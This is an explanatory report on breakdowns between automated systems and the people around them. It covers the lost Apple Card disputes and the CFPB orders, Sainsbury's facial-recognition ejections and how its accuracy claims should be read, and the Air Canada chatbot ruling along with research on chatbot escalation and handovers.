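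Such a check takes little work, but it needs data from both companies. A company in Apple's position can count the messages customers send but has no duty to investigate them. That legal duty falls on a bank in Goldman's position, which doesn't know how many messages were sent. When Bank of America sent customers to an overwhelmed state agency, they at least knew who was supposed to handle their problem, whereas Apple Card customers had good reason to think Goldman was working on their disputes even when it wasn't.

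The order against Apple required it to have procedures to ensure that it passed disputes on to Goldman, and to test any material change to its dispute handling before introducing it. A test that included a customer who ignored the second form would have found the fault. The order against Goldman required procedures for the notices it receives. Neither order explicitly required the companies to compare their counts of disputes.

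### Disputes that did arrive

Many customers whose disputes reached Goldman fared badly too. Between August 2019 and at least December 2021, the CFPB found, Goldman sent about 157,000 acknowledgements late or not at all, and did the same with about 145,000 decision letters. At least one of the two letters was late or missing for about 167,000 notices. (These totals imply that both were late or missing for about 135,000. The CFPB says that Goldman failed to send both letters for about 124,000, which may mean that those customers never received either.)

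The missing acknowledgements made the lost disputes harder to spot. If Goldman had normally confirmed every notice within 30 days, a customer who heard nothing might have suspected that her notice hadn't arrived. But because so many confirmations were late or missing, she could infer very little from not receiving one.

Goldman also failed to correct thousands of billing errors on time and made hundreds of reports to credit agencies before resolving the disputes. In tens of thousands of cases where customers said somebody else had used their card, it held them liable without a reasonable investigation. Matching counts would not have revealed these failures, because a wrongly rejected dispute still counts as received and closed. Finding them requires re-examining a sample of closed cases, with records good enough to reconstruct each decision. Michigan's unemployment agency often lacked such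 records.

Throughout its order, the CFPB blames Goldman's "technological systems, internal processes, and representatives" together, so it is unclear how many errors came from software and how many from staff. Skinner (2022), quoting CNBC, writes that Goldman had automated the logging of disputes through iPhones but had done less to streamline their resolution. According to 9to5Mac, Goldman had built its own platform instead of using the decades-old systems of other large card companies, and later moved resources into automating more of the work on disputes. Customers tend to complain more when complaining is easier, so automating only the first step can leave staff with more cases than they can handle.

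### The $25 million clause

The companies' contract set a target launch date of 1 March 2019. Apple could seek $25 million in liquidated damages (damages fixed in advance) for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused. The CFPB found that this term encouraged an earlier launch.

On 16 August 2019, four days before the launch, Goldman's board saw an outside assessment of the card's readiness. It reported "no significant impediments to launch" but described the disputes system as "not fully ready" because of technological problems. Earlier presentations had mentioned tight timelines, Goldman's first large-scale use of an outsourced customer contact centre, and the possibility of unusually fast growth in customer numbers.

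It is fair to infer that a further postponement could have cost Goldman money, and that the board knew of a weakness in the system that later failed. In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*, Chopra told reporters that the board went ahead because of the clause, but the order doesn't make that finding. The board had also heard that there were no significant obstacles, and Goldman presumably had ordinary commercial reasons to start selling the card. The order doesn't say how long it would have taken to finish the disputes system, so it is unclear whether a repair would have triggered another payment.

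The card went on sale 172 days after the target date, so the clause evidently did not prevent the delay, though the orders don't record who caused it or whether Apple claimed any damages. According to Fortune (2024), the CFPB said that both companies launched despite outside warnings. The orders describe only the warning to Goldman's board, and the order against Apple mentions none.

The clause explains the lost disputes least well. Apple introduced the second form ten months after the launch, and the clause penalised Goldman, not Apple, for delay. At most, the pressure to launch helps explain why Goldman was poorly prepared for the disputes it received.

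### Penalties, and customers who may have missed out

The CFPB fined Apple $25 million and Goldman $45 million, and ordered Goldman to set aside at least $19.8 million for customers. Goldman's total of at least $64.8 million equals the charge under the clause for nearly eight months of delay, though the board could not have made this comparison in 2019.

Most customers covered by the redress were entitled to the full disputed amount plus related charges. If Goldman had received a dispute before 22 September 2021 and had not credited it, the customer was generally to get a letter saying that Goldman might have decided wrongly, with 120 days to request a new investigation. The CFPB also required Goldman to credit the full disputed amount in future whenever it missed the deadline for acknowledging a notice. This gives the bank a financial reason to look for overdue cases in its queue, but it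 can do little about notices that never get there.

The redress has the same limit. The order against Goldman bases payments on disputes that Goldman received with the necessary information and processed in its own system, so disputes that Apple never passed on appear to be excluded. The order against Apple contains no redress scheme. It required Apple to help the CFPB identify the affected customers and their losses, and it mentions possible payments from the agency's penalty fund but does not guarantee any.

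Some of these customers may have got their money another way. 9to5Mac reported in 2022 that Apple and Goldman had given customers a second chance to dispute transactions after complaints. A Goldman spokesperson said the bank had fixed certain problems that arose after the launch and dealt with the customers affected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe*. Apple said it had worked closely with Goldman to help customers, and that it strongly disagreed with the CFPB's description of its conduct. The number of lost disputes that the companies eventually investigated is unknown.

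### What remains of the orders

The CFPB ended the order against Apple on 22 September 2025, more than four years early. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* (2025) describes this as one of a string of early terminations. In the two-page termination document, the CFPB noted that Apple had paid its penalty, cited its legal power to end orders, and waived any alleged failure to comply. Unlike the document that ended US Bank's order, it mentions no steps to prevent future violations. The CFPB also did not find that Apple had repaired the routing.

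Apple's first sworn report on its compliance would have been due on 23 October 2025, a month after the termination. The CFPB had also required Apple to keep records of complaints and of its testing. The order no longer requires Apple to produce that evidence, and the public has no official confirmation that an unfinished form can no longer stop a dispute.

The order against Goldman appears to remain in force. It runs until at least October 2029 unless the agency ends it early. CFPB's case page, *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, showed no termination in late July 2026. Earlier that month, the CFPB docket for the case listed only the original order and Goldman's consent to it. The agency had announced the termination of Apple's order on the equivalent page, *Apple Inc*.

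But Goldman is leaving the business. ConsumerAffairs' *Chase poised to take over Apple credit card program* reports that JPMorgan Chase agreed in January 2026 to take over the card, in a transition that should last about two years. Goldman must get the new bank's written agreement to comply with the applicable parts of Goldman's order. But the CFPB exempted successors from the automatic credit for a missed acknowledgement and from having to test material changes in how the bank handles disputes. Apple's duty to test such changes ended with its order. Apple will presumably have to send disputes to a different bank, and neither order will require Apple or JPMorgan Chase to test the new connection before customers depend on it.

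## Sainsbury's: shoppers ejected after facial recognition alerts

Managers at two London branches of Sainsbury's, the UK's second-largest supermarket chain, made innocent customers leave in 2026 after alerts from a facial recognition system. Unlike the Apple Card disputes, which went missing before they reached anyone who could investigate, these alerts reached staff promptly, but staff acted on them against the wrong people. Sainsbury's and its supplier, the British company Facewatch, blame human error in both cases and say the software worked correctly. The public evidence is mainly interviews with the two customers and short company statements, and no court has tested it.

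### From the camera to the aisle

Cameras near the entrance capture each customer's face. Software converts the face into measurements and compares them with a watchlist of people shops have reported for theft, violence or other incidents. If a match is close enough, the system alerts the store, where a manager should verify it before staff approach anyone. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported in July 2026 that alerts arrived within four seconds, compared with an average of nine in January.

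Sainsbury's *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026) says that trained colleagues review every alert before they act. Facewatch says its own check uses two algorithms and trained facial analysts. The manager's job is harder than the analyst's because an analyst compares two pictures, while a manager has to find the person in the shop, who may have walked well away from the camera.

The watchlist depends largely on what shop staff report. Sainsbury's says alerts are based on criminal behaviour reported by the store or by other Facewatch customers nearby. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), an unsigned blog article, summarises a 2022 complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). According to the complaint, staff could add somebody without a police report or a conviction, and shops shared entries with others up to eight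 miles away in London and up to 46 miles away in very rural areas. Facewatch may have changed these rules since.

Staff can therefore eject an innocent person even if the software never mistakes one face for another. Staff at a B&M discount store in Cardiff wrongly added Byron Long to the watchlist and later accused him of shoplifting. SmarterArticles reports that they said he had taken £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit, when he had actually paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. The software presumably recognised Long correctly, since the face on the list was his own.

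### Warren Rajah at Elephant and Castle

Warren Rajah, a 42-year-old data strategist, was shopping at his local Sainsbury's on 27 January when two managers and a security guard surrounded him. According to Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error*, they asked to see his "bar code". He didn't know what they meant, so he showed them his Nectar loyalty card. *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender*, a BBC report by Pavlyuk, describes how one member of staff looked back and forth between Rajah and her phone, then nodded to her colleagues. They took his shopping and escorted him out. When he asked why, they pointed to a poster about facial recognition and told him to contact Facewatch.

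The system had flagged another man in the store at the time, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper wrongly misidentified by staff says he felt like ‘criminal’*. Facewatch confirmed that Rajah was not in its database and that none of its alerts had been about him. Sainsbury's apologised, offered him a £75 voucher and promised to give the store's managers extra training. It told the BBC that the technology had never misidentified anyone in its stores and that this was the first time a store manager had approached the wrong person.

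The alert was correct, but staff connected it to the wrong person in front of them. The software had not flagged Rajah, so he was not a false positive. Unlike the students in Skitka's flight task, staff did not follow a wrong output. By Rajah's account, they did check, but the woman with the phone compared his face with the screen and reached the wrong answer.

Neither company has said how closely the two men resembled each other, or whether the phone showed only the watchlist photograph or also a picture taken at the door that day, showing the man's clothes. It is also unclear how long after the alert staff approached Rajah, and whether they ever found the other man.

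### Matt Arnold at East Dulwich

Matt Arnold, a 46-year-old comedy promoter, was buying drinks and snacks for a show on 6 August. He had scanned everything and his Nectar card at a self-service checkout and was waiting for someone to approve the alcohol. Two managers came instead and said they couldn't serve him because of an incident earlier in the week. Arnold says they told him the AI had identified him. He refused to let them walk him out and left by himself. About five minutes later a friend came in, paid for the same trolley of goods and took them to the show.

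As Arnold left, he saw his own face circled in red on a monitor, which is hard to reconcile with a simple mix-up between two customers. In a statement quoted in Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*, Facewatch said it had sent "a correct alert", which the retailer then mishandled and miscommunicated. Sainsbury's also blamed human error. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* reports that the software had correctly identified someone else, but the statements quoted there and in Asian Trader do not specify whom the alert concerned.

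The circle would make sense if the alert concerned Arnold himself. Staff might have added his picture to the watchlist by mistake, as at B&M, and the software might then have correctly matched him to that entry. Facewatch could still call that alert correct. If the managers instead confused Arnold with another customer, the circle might have appeared because the monitor marks every face it detects, or because someone selected him on the screen. An old alert could have added to the confusion, since Sainsbury's says alerts stay on staff devices for up to an hour. The published statements don't settle what happened, though the companies' records probably could.

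Sainsbury's apologised the next day and sent Arnold £150 in vouchers, which he gave to a food bank. At Sainsbury's request, Facewatch suspended alerts at the store while the supermarket investigated and retrained staff. TechRadar's *Sainsbury’s 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper* reports that the alerts were back on by October, which Facewatch confirmed. Sainsbury's declined to comment on the record, and neither company appears to have published the investigation's findings.

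### A growing network

Sainsbury's began using facial recognition in two stores in September 2025 and had it in seven by January 2026. By July it was in 55 stores, and the company planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting*. Sainsbury's kept to this plan after Arnold's ejection, and SmarterArticles still described the expansion as under way at the end of November.

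Sainsbury's has a serious reason to want the system. Its January announcement cites a survey by the shopworkers' union Usdaw in which 77% of staff had been verbally abused and 53% had been threatened. Facewatch argues that a warning gives workers time to stay calm or get help when someone with a history of violence comes in. In the first two stores, Sainsbury's recorded 46% less theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour, and 92% of offenders did not return.

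These results are promising but don't show how much the cameras achieved. The announcement mentions no comparison with similar stores without cameras, and two stores are a small sample. The 92% figure also depends on the watchlist being accurate, because an innocent customer on the list who chose to shop elsewhere would count as an offender who had not returned.

Facewatch is also extending its links with the police. SmarterArticles reports that in October the company began testing a service that sends incident reports, camera footage and witness statements to participating forces, which it declined to name. A mistaken entry could then get an innocent person into trouble with the police as well as ejected from a shop.

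### 99.98% of what?

Sainsbury's answered both complaints by repeating that the system is 99.98% accurate. That figure means little unless readers know whether it is a percentage of all visits, all alerts, or all visits by people on the watchlist.

IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* reports that Facewatch sent British retailers 297,433 alerts from January to June 2026. The number of store visits scanned to produce them is not public, so the following table assumes 500 million.

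| What the 99.98% might measure | Wrong alerts per million visits | Wrong alerts in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Visits handled correctly | 200 | 100,000 |
| Alerts that are correct | 0.12 | 59 |
| Visits by listed people that trigger an alert | Unknown | Unknown |

If every error is a wrong alert, as in the first row, a third of all alerts would be wrong. On the second reading, a shop would send away an innocent customer because of a false match about once in eight million visits, assuming staff acted on every alert. The first reading gives nearly 1,700 times as many wrong alerts as the second, although both are ordinary uses of the word "accuracy".

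The third row corresponds to the "true recognition rate" defined by the College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales. Testers put known people, such as police officers, on a watchlist and count how often the system spots them as they walk past. A high rate means that the system misses few listed people, but the rate doesn't measure how many other people the system flags, so the College's guidance uses two measures of accuracy.

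If one visitor in 10,000 were on the watchlist, a camera that never sent an alert would handle 99.99% of visits correctly. A claim to handle 99.98% correctly, even if true, would therefore be weak evidence that a system is good.

According to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners*, Facewatch says its 99.98% figure comes from live testing in shops and covers both algorithms and a human review. It describes the remaining 0.02% as a "tolerance band", not a misidentification rate, and says further checks should filter it out before an alert reaches staff. That suggests even fewer wrong alerts than the table's second row, but if the figure already includes human review, it is unclear which checks remain. Facewatch has also advertised 99.87% accuracy "in live conditions". If both figures measure the same thing, the newer one is a sixfold reduction in errors,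 but nobody outside the company can tell without the underlying counts.

An average can also hide differences between groups of customers. Facewatch says that modern algorithms have "pretty much eliminated" racial bias. But the Home Office has acknowledged that facial recognition cameras are more likely to misidentify black and Asian people than white people, and women than men, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems*. If the system sent 200 wrong alerts per million visits overall, and a tenth of visitors faced ten times the risk of the rest, that tenth would be wrongly flagged about 1,050 times per million visits, and everybody else about 105 times.

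By the companies' account, neither Rajah's case nor Arnold's would count as an error under any of these definitions, because the 99.98% figure excludes what happens after an alert reaches the store. Staff mistakes could easily outnumber the software's. If staff approached the wrong customer after one in 1,000 correct alerts, they would have confronted about 297 innocent people in those six months, five times the 59 wrong alerts in the table. Sainsbury's records every misidentification, according to 24tv.ua's *Британський супермаркет призупинив ШІ-сканування облич після помилки з покупцем*, a Ukrainian report based on a Guardian article. Dividing the number of those cases by the number of customers staff approached would measure a shopper's risk better than the 99.98% figure does.

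### Is "human error" a fair explanation?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame the nearest human for a failure that person could only partly control. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Her 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*, discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which people focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

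The statements about Rajah and Arnold fit the pattern. Sainsbury's blamed people rather than the technology for both ejections, and defended the technology's accuracy. Yet the technology had created the task that staff got wrong, since no manager would have searched the shop for a face without an alert.

Finding the right customer from a picture is difficult. Suppose a manager would mistake 1% of customers for the man in the picture, and 200 other customers are in the store. On average, two innocent customers would seem to match. If she walked round and stopped at the first person who fitted, she would choose the wrong one more than half the time, even if she was certain to recognise the right man when she saw him. In testimony to Canadian MPs, published by openparliament.ca (2022), Professor Rob Jenkins supported human checks because they can catch egregious errors, but he warned that people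 given the final decision on a face should be expected to introduce errors of their own.

Staff might make fewer mistakes if alerts included a picture taken at the door, because they could then look for clothing, such as a red coat, as well as a face. If alerts expired after a few minutes, staff would also be less likely to apply them to a later customer. The companies have published little about what staff see, so some of these features may already exist.

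It is harder to judge whether poor training contributed to the errors. Sainsbury's says that trained managers review every match, but it provided more training after both incidents. It had announced the system's extension to Elephant and Castle only a week before staff ejected Rajah, so they may have had very little practice with it. The original training may have been too short, or people may make such mistakes even when well trained. In either case, a company that puts the same check into 150 more stores should expect more mistakes.

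The time staff are allowed for responding to an alert is unknown. An alert that arrives in four seconds gives them an early warning but does not oblige them to act that quickly. Managers may still feel hurried if they think a thief could leave or a violent customer could hurt a colleague. Arnold said he sympathised with the staff, whom he considered poorly equipped to use the system under pressure.

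The managers nevertheless had more control than Elish's idea usually allows for. They could have asked Rajah his name or told him what he was supposed to have done. At East Dulwich, Arnold had scanned a full trolley of goods and a loyalty card that presumably identified him, which was good reason to pause. If the managers ignored this because the system had flagged someone, automation bias would be a reasonable explanation. They could also have watched or offered help instead of ejecting anybody on the basis of a face alone, and a mistake would then have done the customer little harm.

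"Human error" is therefore a true but incomplete explanation, at least in Rajah's case. The managers made the last mistake, but their employer chose the procedure and the training. Sainsbury's accepted some responsibility as a company by apologising, paying compensation and stopping the alerts at East Dulwich. Stopping the alerts makes little sense unless the safety of the software depends on the staff who use it. Experiments on how people divide blame between software and its overseers test this more directly than two press statements can.

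### Clearing one's name

Customers ejected from a shop may not know what they are accused of or who accused them. Sainsbury's staff directed both men to Facewatch. To learn whether he was on its database, Rajah had to make a subject access request, a legal request for his personal data, and send a photograph and a copy of his passport. Facewatch says it needs these to avoid disclosing sensitive information to the wrong person and deletes them afterwards. Facewatch then told Rajah that it had played no part in the decision to approach him, and referred him back to Sainsbury's.

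Facewatch and Sainsbury's could both answer truthfully and still leave Rajah without an explanation, much as Apple's and Goldman's records could each look complete. Facewatch knew who was on the list but not why a manager had chosen Rajah. Sainsbury's could ask its manager, but its staff had sent Rajah to Facewatch. He had to give his passport to Facewatch, a company he had never heard of, to establish that it held nothing about him.

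Errors are harder to correct when the person really is on the list. Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old retired health and safety professional, had to leave a Home Bargains store in February 2026, according to SmarterArticles. He rang the number on the Facewatch poster and heard a recording that told him to send an email. He learned only through a subject access request that the database wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident. He then had to show that he was not involved, which might have required footage that only the shop held.

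TechRadar reports that Facewatch deletes the measurements of unmatched faces within milliseconds but keeps cropped photographs for up to seven days to review incidents. Sainsbury's said in its January announcement that the image of anyone the system doesn't recognise is "deleted instantly". Deleting pictures quickly protects the privacy of millions of shoppers, but if a customer complains after two weeks, part of the audit trail may be gone.

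A copy of the alert, with the reason and the time, would let a customer challenge the decision on the spot. Staff might reasonably hesitate to show a customer someone else's photograph, but they could at least provide a reference number and the store's contact details. The store could then check the alert and its footage, and ask for a passport only if the customer turned out to be on the list.

### Rite Aid and Foodstuffs North Island

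The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran a similar system with far fewer safeguards. From 2012 to 2020, staff confronted and sometimes expelled customers because of bad matches, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023. It alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had filled the watchlist with poor pictures, and had failed to train staff properly or track false positives. The FTC also alleged that in one five-day period the system produced more than 900 alerts for one person on the watchlist, in over 130 stores.

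Rite Aid settled but said it disagreed with the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The settlement banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. If it used such a system later, it would have to tell customers when it added them to a watchlist and when it acted against them because of a match. The same rule would have helped both Rajah and Clayton.

The FTC blamed the company for how staff used the alerts, and did not treat staff mistakes as separate from the technology. The British regulator, the ICO, has been less forceful with Facewatch. SmarterArticles says that in 2022 the ICO told Facewatch it had breached data protection rules in eight respects. The ICO closed its inspection in 2023 without requiring further action, satisfied that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose.

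Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, was already using facial recognition in 29 stores in November 2022 but would not say which ones, according to *Facial recognition at 29 Foodstuffs North Island stores* (O'Shea, 2022). In 2024 it ran a formal six-month trial in 25 stores, monitored by New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner. Two trained staff had to verify each match. Stores did not share their watchlists, so, unlike in Facewatch's network, a mistaken entry at one store could not cause a customer to be flagged at another.

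The Commissioner's inquiry report, published in June 2025, gave the kind of counts that are missing in Britain. The cameras scanned faces about 226 million times, often scanning the same person more than once, and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them. If the other 534 were all wrong, the system was right on 99.9998% of scans but only 69% of alerts. Some of the 534 may have been real matches that staff could not confirm, and the error rate per visit would be higher than the rate per scan. A company could still truthfully advertise the first figure when staff had not confirmed nearly a third of its alerts.

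The check evidently stopped most doubtful alerts from reaching a customer, but not all. In April 2024, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua wrongly told a Māori woman, Te Ani Solomon, that she was a trespassed thief and had to leave. Foodstuffs apologised and called it human error. During the trial, the company also raised the similarity score needed for an alert from 90% to 92.5%. This should leave staff with fewer doubtful matches to judge, but also cause the system to miss more people who are on the list.

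## Air Canada: a chatbot's promise that staff refused to honour

In November 2022 the chatbot on Air Canada's website told a bereaved customer that they could claim a cheaper fare after flying. Staff later applied the airline's actual rule and refused the claim. They set aside what the chatbot had told the customer, whereas managers at Sainsbury's had acted on what the software sent them. The main source is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Unlike the settlements and unfinished lawsuits in the earlier cases, it contains findings by an adjudicator who had weighed both sides' evidence.

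### The chatbot, the web page and the telephone

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto the same day. Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with a different rule, under which the airline did not accept requests after a trip.

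Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day to ask how big the discount might be. An employee estimated the fare at $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when a customer had to apply for the discount. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, one back to Vancouver for $845.38.

Moffatt applied for the lower fare on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline into February. On 5 February they sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the policy page, and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not refund the difference. Air Canada says it gave Moffatt a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt says they did not accept it.

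Moffatt had applied the day before flying home, when their trip was arguably not over, so the claim might have met even the web page's rule. The tribunal did not discuss this, and other conditions on the page may have excluded the claim.

### Why the airline had to pay

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, in which a seller carelessly gives a customer false or misleading information. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this cost them money. Rivers found all five. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would pay full fare.

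Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He answered that the chatbot is part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site, whether it appears on a fixed page or in a chat.

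The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was more trustworthy than another. The chatbot's answer looked complete, although somebody about to spend $1,600 might have been expected to follow the link in it. Air Canada's last defence, based on its contract terms, failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

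Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and tribunal fees, the total came to $812.02. (The fares, taxes and charges he lists actually give damages of $670.88. Two of his additions are $10 out, both at Moffatt's expense.)

The ruling carries little weight as a precedent. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000 (McKeen, 2024, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*). Moffatt can enforce the order through the Provincial Court, but other courts can disagree with its reasoning. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, without lawyers on either side, and Air Canada offered no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that produced a clear contract term might do better. Rivers also did not specify how much testing a company must do to show reasonable care. A legal commentary also called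 *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental development of earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

### Nobody compared the answers

The employees followed the policy page, which was correct, and gave the chatbot's answer no weight, so automation bias does not explain their refusal. The customer experienced the website, the chatbot and the telephone line as one company, but apparently nobody at Air Canada had the job of checking that all three gave the same answer, or of deciding which answer counted once a customer had relied on the wrong one. The employee who admitted the mistake passed it on for correction, which could help later customers but not Moffatt.

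In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) at the technology company T-Tech tested how many of the facts in staff replies were also available to the company's chatbot. They split 2,760 replies about a customer referral programme into 8,680 factual claims, and a program checked each claim against the documents and customer records the chatbot could use. The program could fully verify only about 75% of the claims, and 45% of the replies contained at least one claim or question that it could not resolve.

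An unverified claim may still be true. About half of the unresolved claims involved customer records that were missing or incomplete on the chatbot's side. The rest included rules that staff applied but nobody had written down where the software could find them. Editors and developers used the results to revise the documents and give the chatbot access to more records. Air Canada seems to have lacked this kind of reconciliation.

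### What makes a chatbot hand over

A chatbot can transfer a case when the customer asks for a person, the topic is on a list, or the software estimates that it is likely to be wrong. Some systems also react to signs of frustration.

Customers ask for a person only if they know they need one, and Moffatt, who had received a clear answer, had no reason to seek a second opinion. Software can also offer a transfer to a person without starting one. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb rebuilt its support assistant partly for this reason. In the old version, one model made the decisions and wrote the replies, so it could write that an agent would help even when it had not started a transfer. In the new version, one model decides on transfers and another writes the reply, whose wording cannot start a transfer.

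A topic rule sends certain subjects to staff whatever the model decides. Airbnb's system does this with safety-sensitive messages and identity checks, and its engineers accept some false alarms in order to miss fewer serious cases. Such a rule fails when nobody has foreseen the topic or when the customer describes it vaguely. For example, "I need to change my trip" can lead Airbnb's assistant to apply the wrong policy when it should have asked a clarifying question. A rule that sent every bereavement query to staff might not have helped Moffatt, who spoke to an employee on the first day without learning of the contradiction.

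For transfers based on low confidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a threshold. Let *l* be the cost of a person's time and *w* the larger cost of a wrong answer. If the software judges its own accuracy correctly, total costs are lowest when it transfers every case in which its estimated chance of being right is below

1 − *l*/*w*.

If it costs $8 for staff to answer a question and $800 when the software answers wrongly, roughly what Air Canada had to pay, the software should answer only when it is at least 99% likely to be right. If only one in 50 wrongly informed customers pursues a claim, the company's expected cost per wrong answer falls to $16 and its threshold to 50%, although each of those customers still loses as much. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore let its chatbot give unreliable answers far more often than its customers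 would want.

Software also misjudges its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. Some usually acted even when they were right little more than half the time, while others transferred most cases even at 90% accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted which a model would do. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as a transfer, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. Results may differ for support chats and newer models, so a company has to measure how accurate the model it uses must be before it acts rather than transfers a case.

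Tests of customer-service software increasingly check how it handles transfers to a person. Under the strict check in *SCOPE* (2026), giving the customer a phone number or a link to a general help page does not count as a transfer. The software passes if it transfers a case that warrants it or keeps one that doesn't. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports one run of the customer-service test tau2-bench in which one of GPT-5-mini's 11 failures was a premature transfer, which is too few to establish a rate.

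*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for a program that sorts urgent cases. Precision is the share of transfers that customers needed, and recall is the share of needed transfers that took place. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 customers need a person. If both measures are 90%, 100 of those customers don't get one, and 100 others are transferred unnecessarily. If fewer customers needed a person and the program made errors at the same rates, a larger share of its transfers would be unnecessary, as happens with fraud flags when fraud is rare.

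### What should travel with the case

Staff who receive a case need to know what the customer wants and was told, which rule or document the software relied on, what it has already tried, and why it stopped. Moffatt's screenshot supplied the most important of these facts, which was what the chatbot had told the customer. Without it, a customer might have struggled to prove what the chatbot had promised.

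The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard, adds the next action, anything blocking it and the policies that apply. The recipient must accept the case before responsibility moves, which would prevent two teams from each assuming that the other had it. The lost Apple Card disputes illustrate this danger. Software that stops must also record a reason, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or a limit on its authority. A policy conflict fits Moffatt's case, but the software could have recorded it only if it had compared its answer with the page it linked to.

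A short summary can leave out too much. When Airbnb's engineers passed only the cited documents from one model to another, the second model had no information about why an option was unavailable. A person taking over would presumably have the same difficulty.

Good handovers also take time. In a warm transfer, the first agent introduces the case to the next, while in a cold transfer the customer has to start again. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) models this choice mathematically and finds that, in the extreme case, a firm focused on throughput always uses cold transfers.

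### Speed, quality and angry customers

The strongest field evidence comes from Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an August 2024 experiment with 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba gave 302 randomly chosen workers a program that handled standard queries under their supervision, while they answered all other queries themselves. The other workers answered all queries without it.

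The program shortened chats about standard queries by roughly 15% but lowered their ratings by 0.41 on a five-point scale. It did not significantly change how many customers came back with the same problem within a week, although an hour-by-hour analysis did find significantly more repeat contacts. Workers who had the program received slightly better ratings on the queries they still answered alone, apparently because they switched between chats less often. Across all chats, service was 3% faster with no significant change in quality, even though standard queries made up less than 10% of the total.

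Workers took over 65% of the chats that the program started. The table compares each group with similar chats that workers handled alone.

| How the chat went | Share | Duration | Customers returning within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software found the problem too hard for the program | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Monitoring software detected frustration or doubt | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
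| A worker stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

(Wang and colleagues give the changes in duration as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and 64.6%, apparently by reading the coefficients of a logarithmic model as percentages. The table converts them.)

Technical handovers added time but preserved quality. Alerts about customers' frustration tended to come late in a chat, and workers who then took over sent fewer messages, looked for less information and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these customers were already lost. Pay may have contributed, because the description of pay for standard queries mentions volume but no bonus for quality.

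The comparison may explain part of the bad result for frustrated customers. Alibaba could assign the program at random, but not customers' frustration. The matched chats were similar in topic, customer and worker, but many of the customers in them may never have become angry. The low ratings in the last row are also a reason not to count a chat as a success just because it ended without staff. Wang and colleagues attribute these ratings to the program's style of communication because customers did not return more often, but some may have given up.

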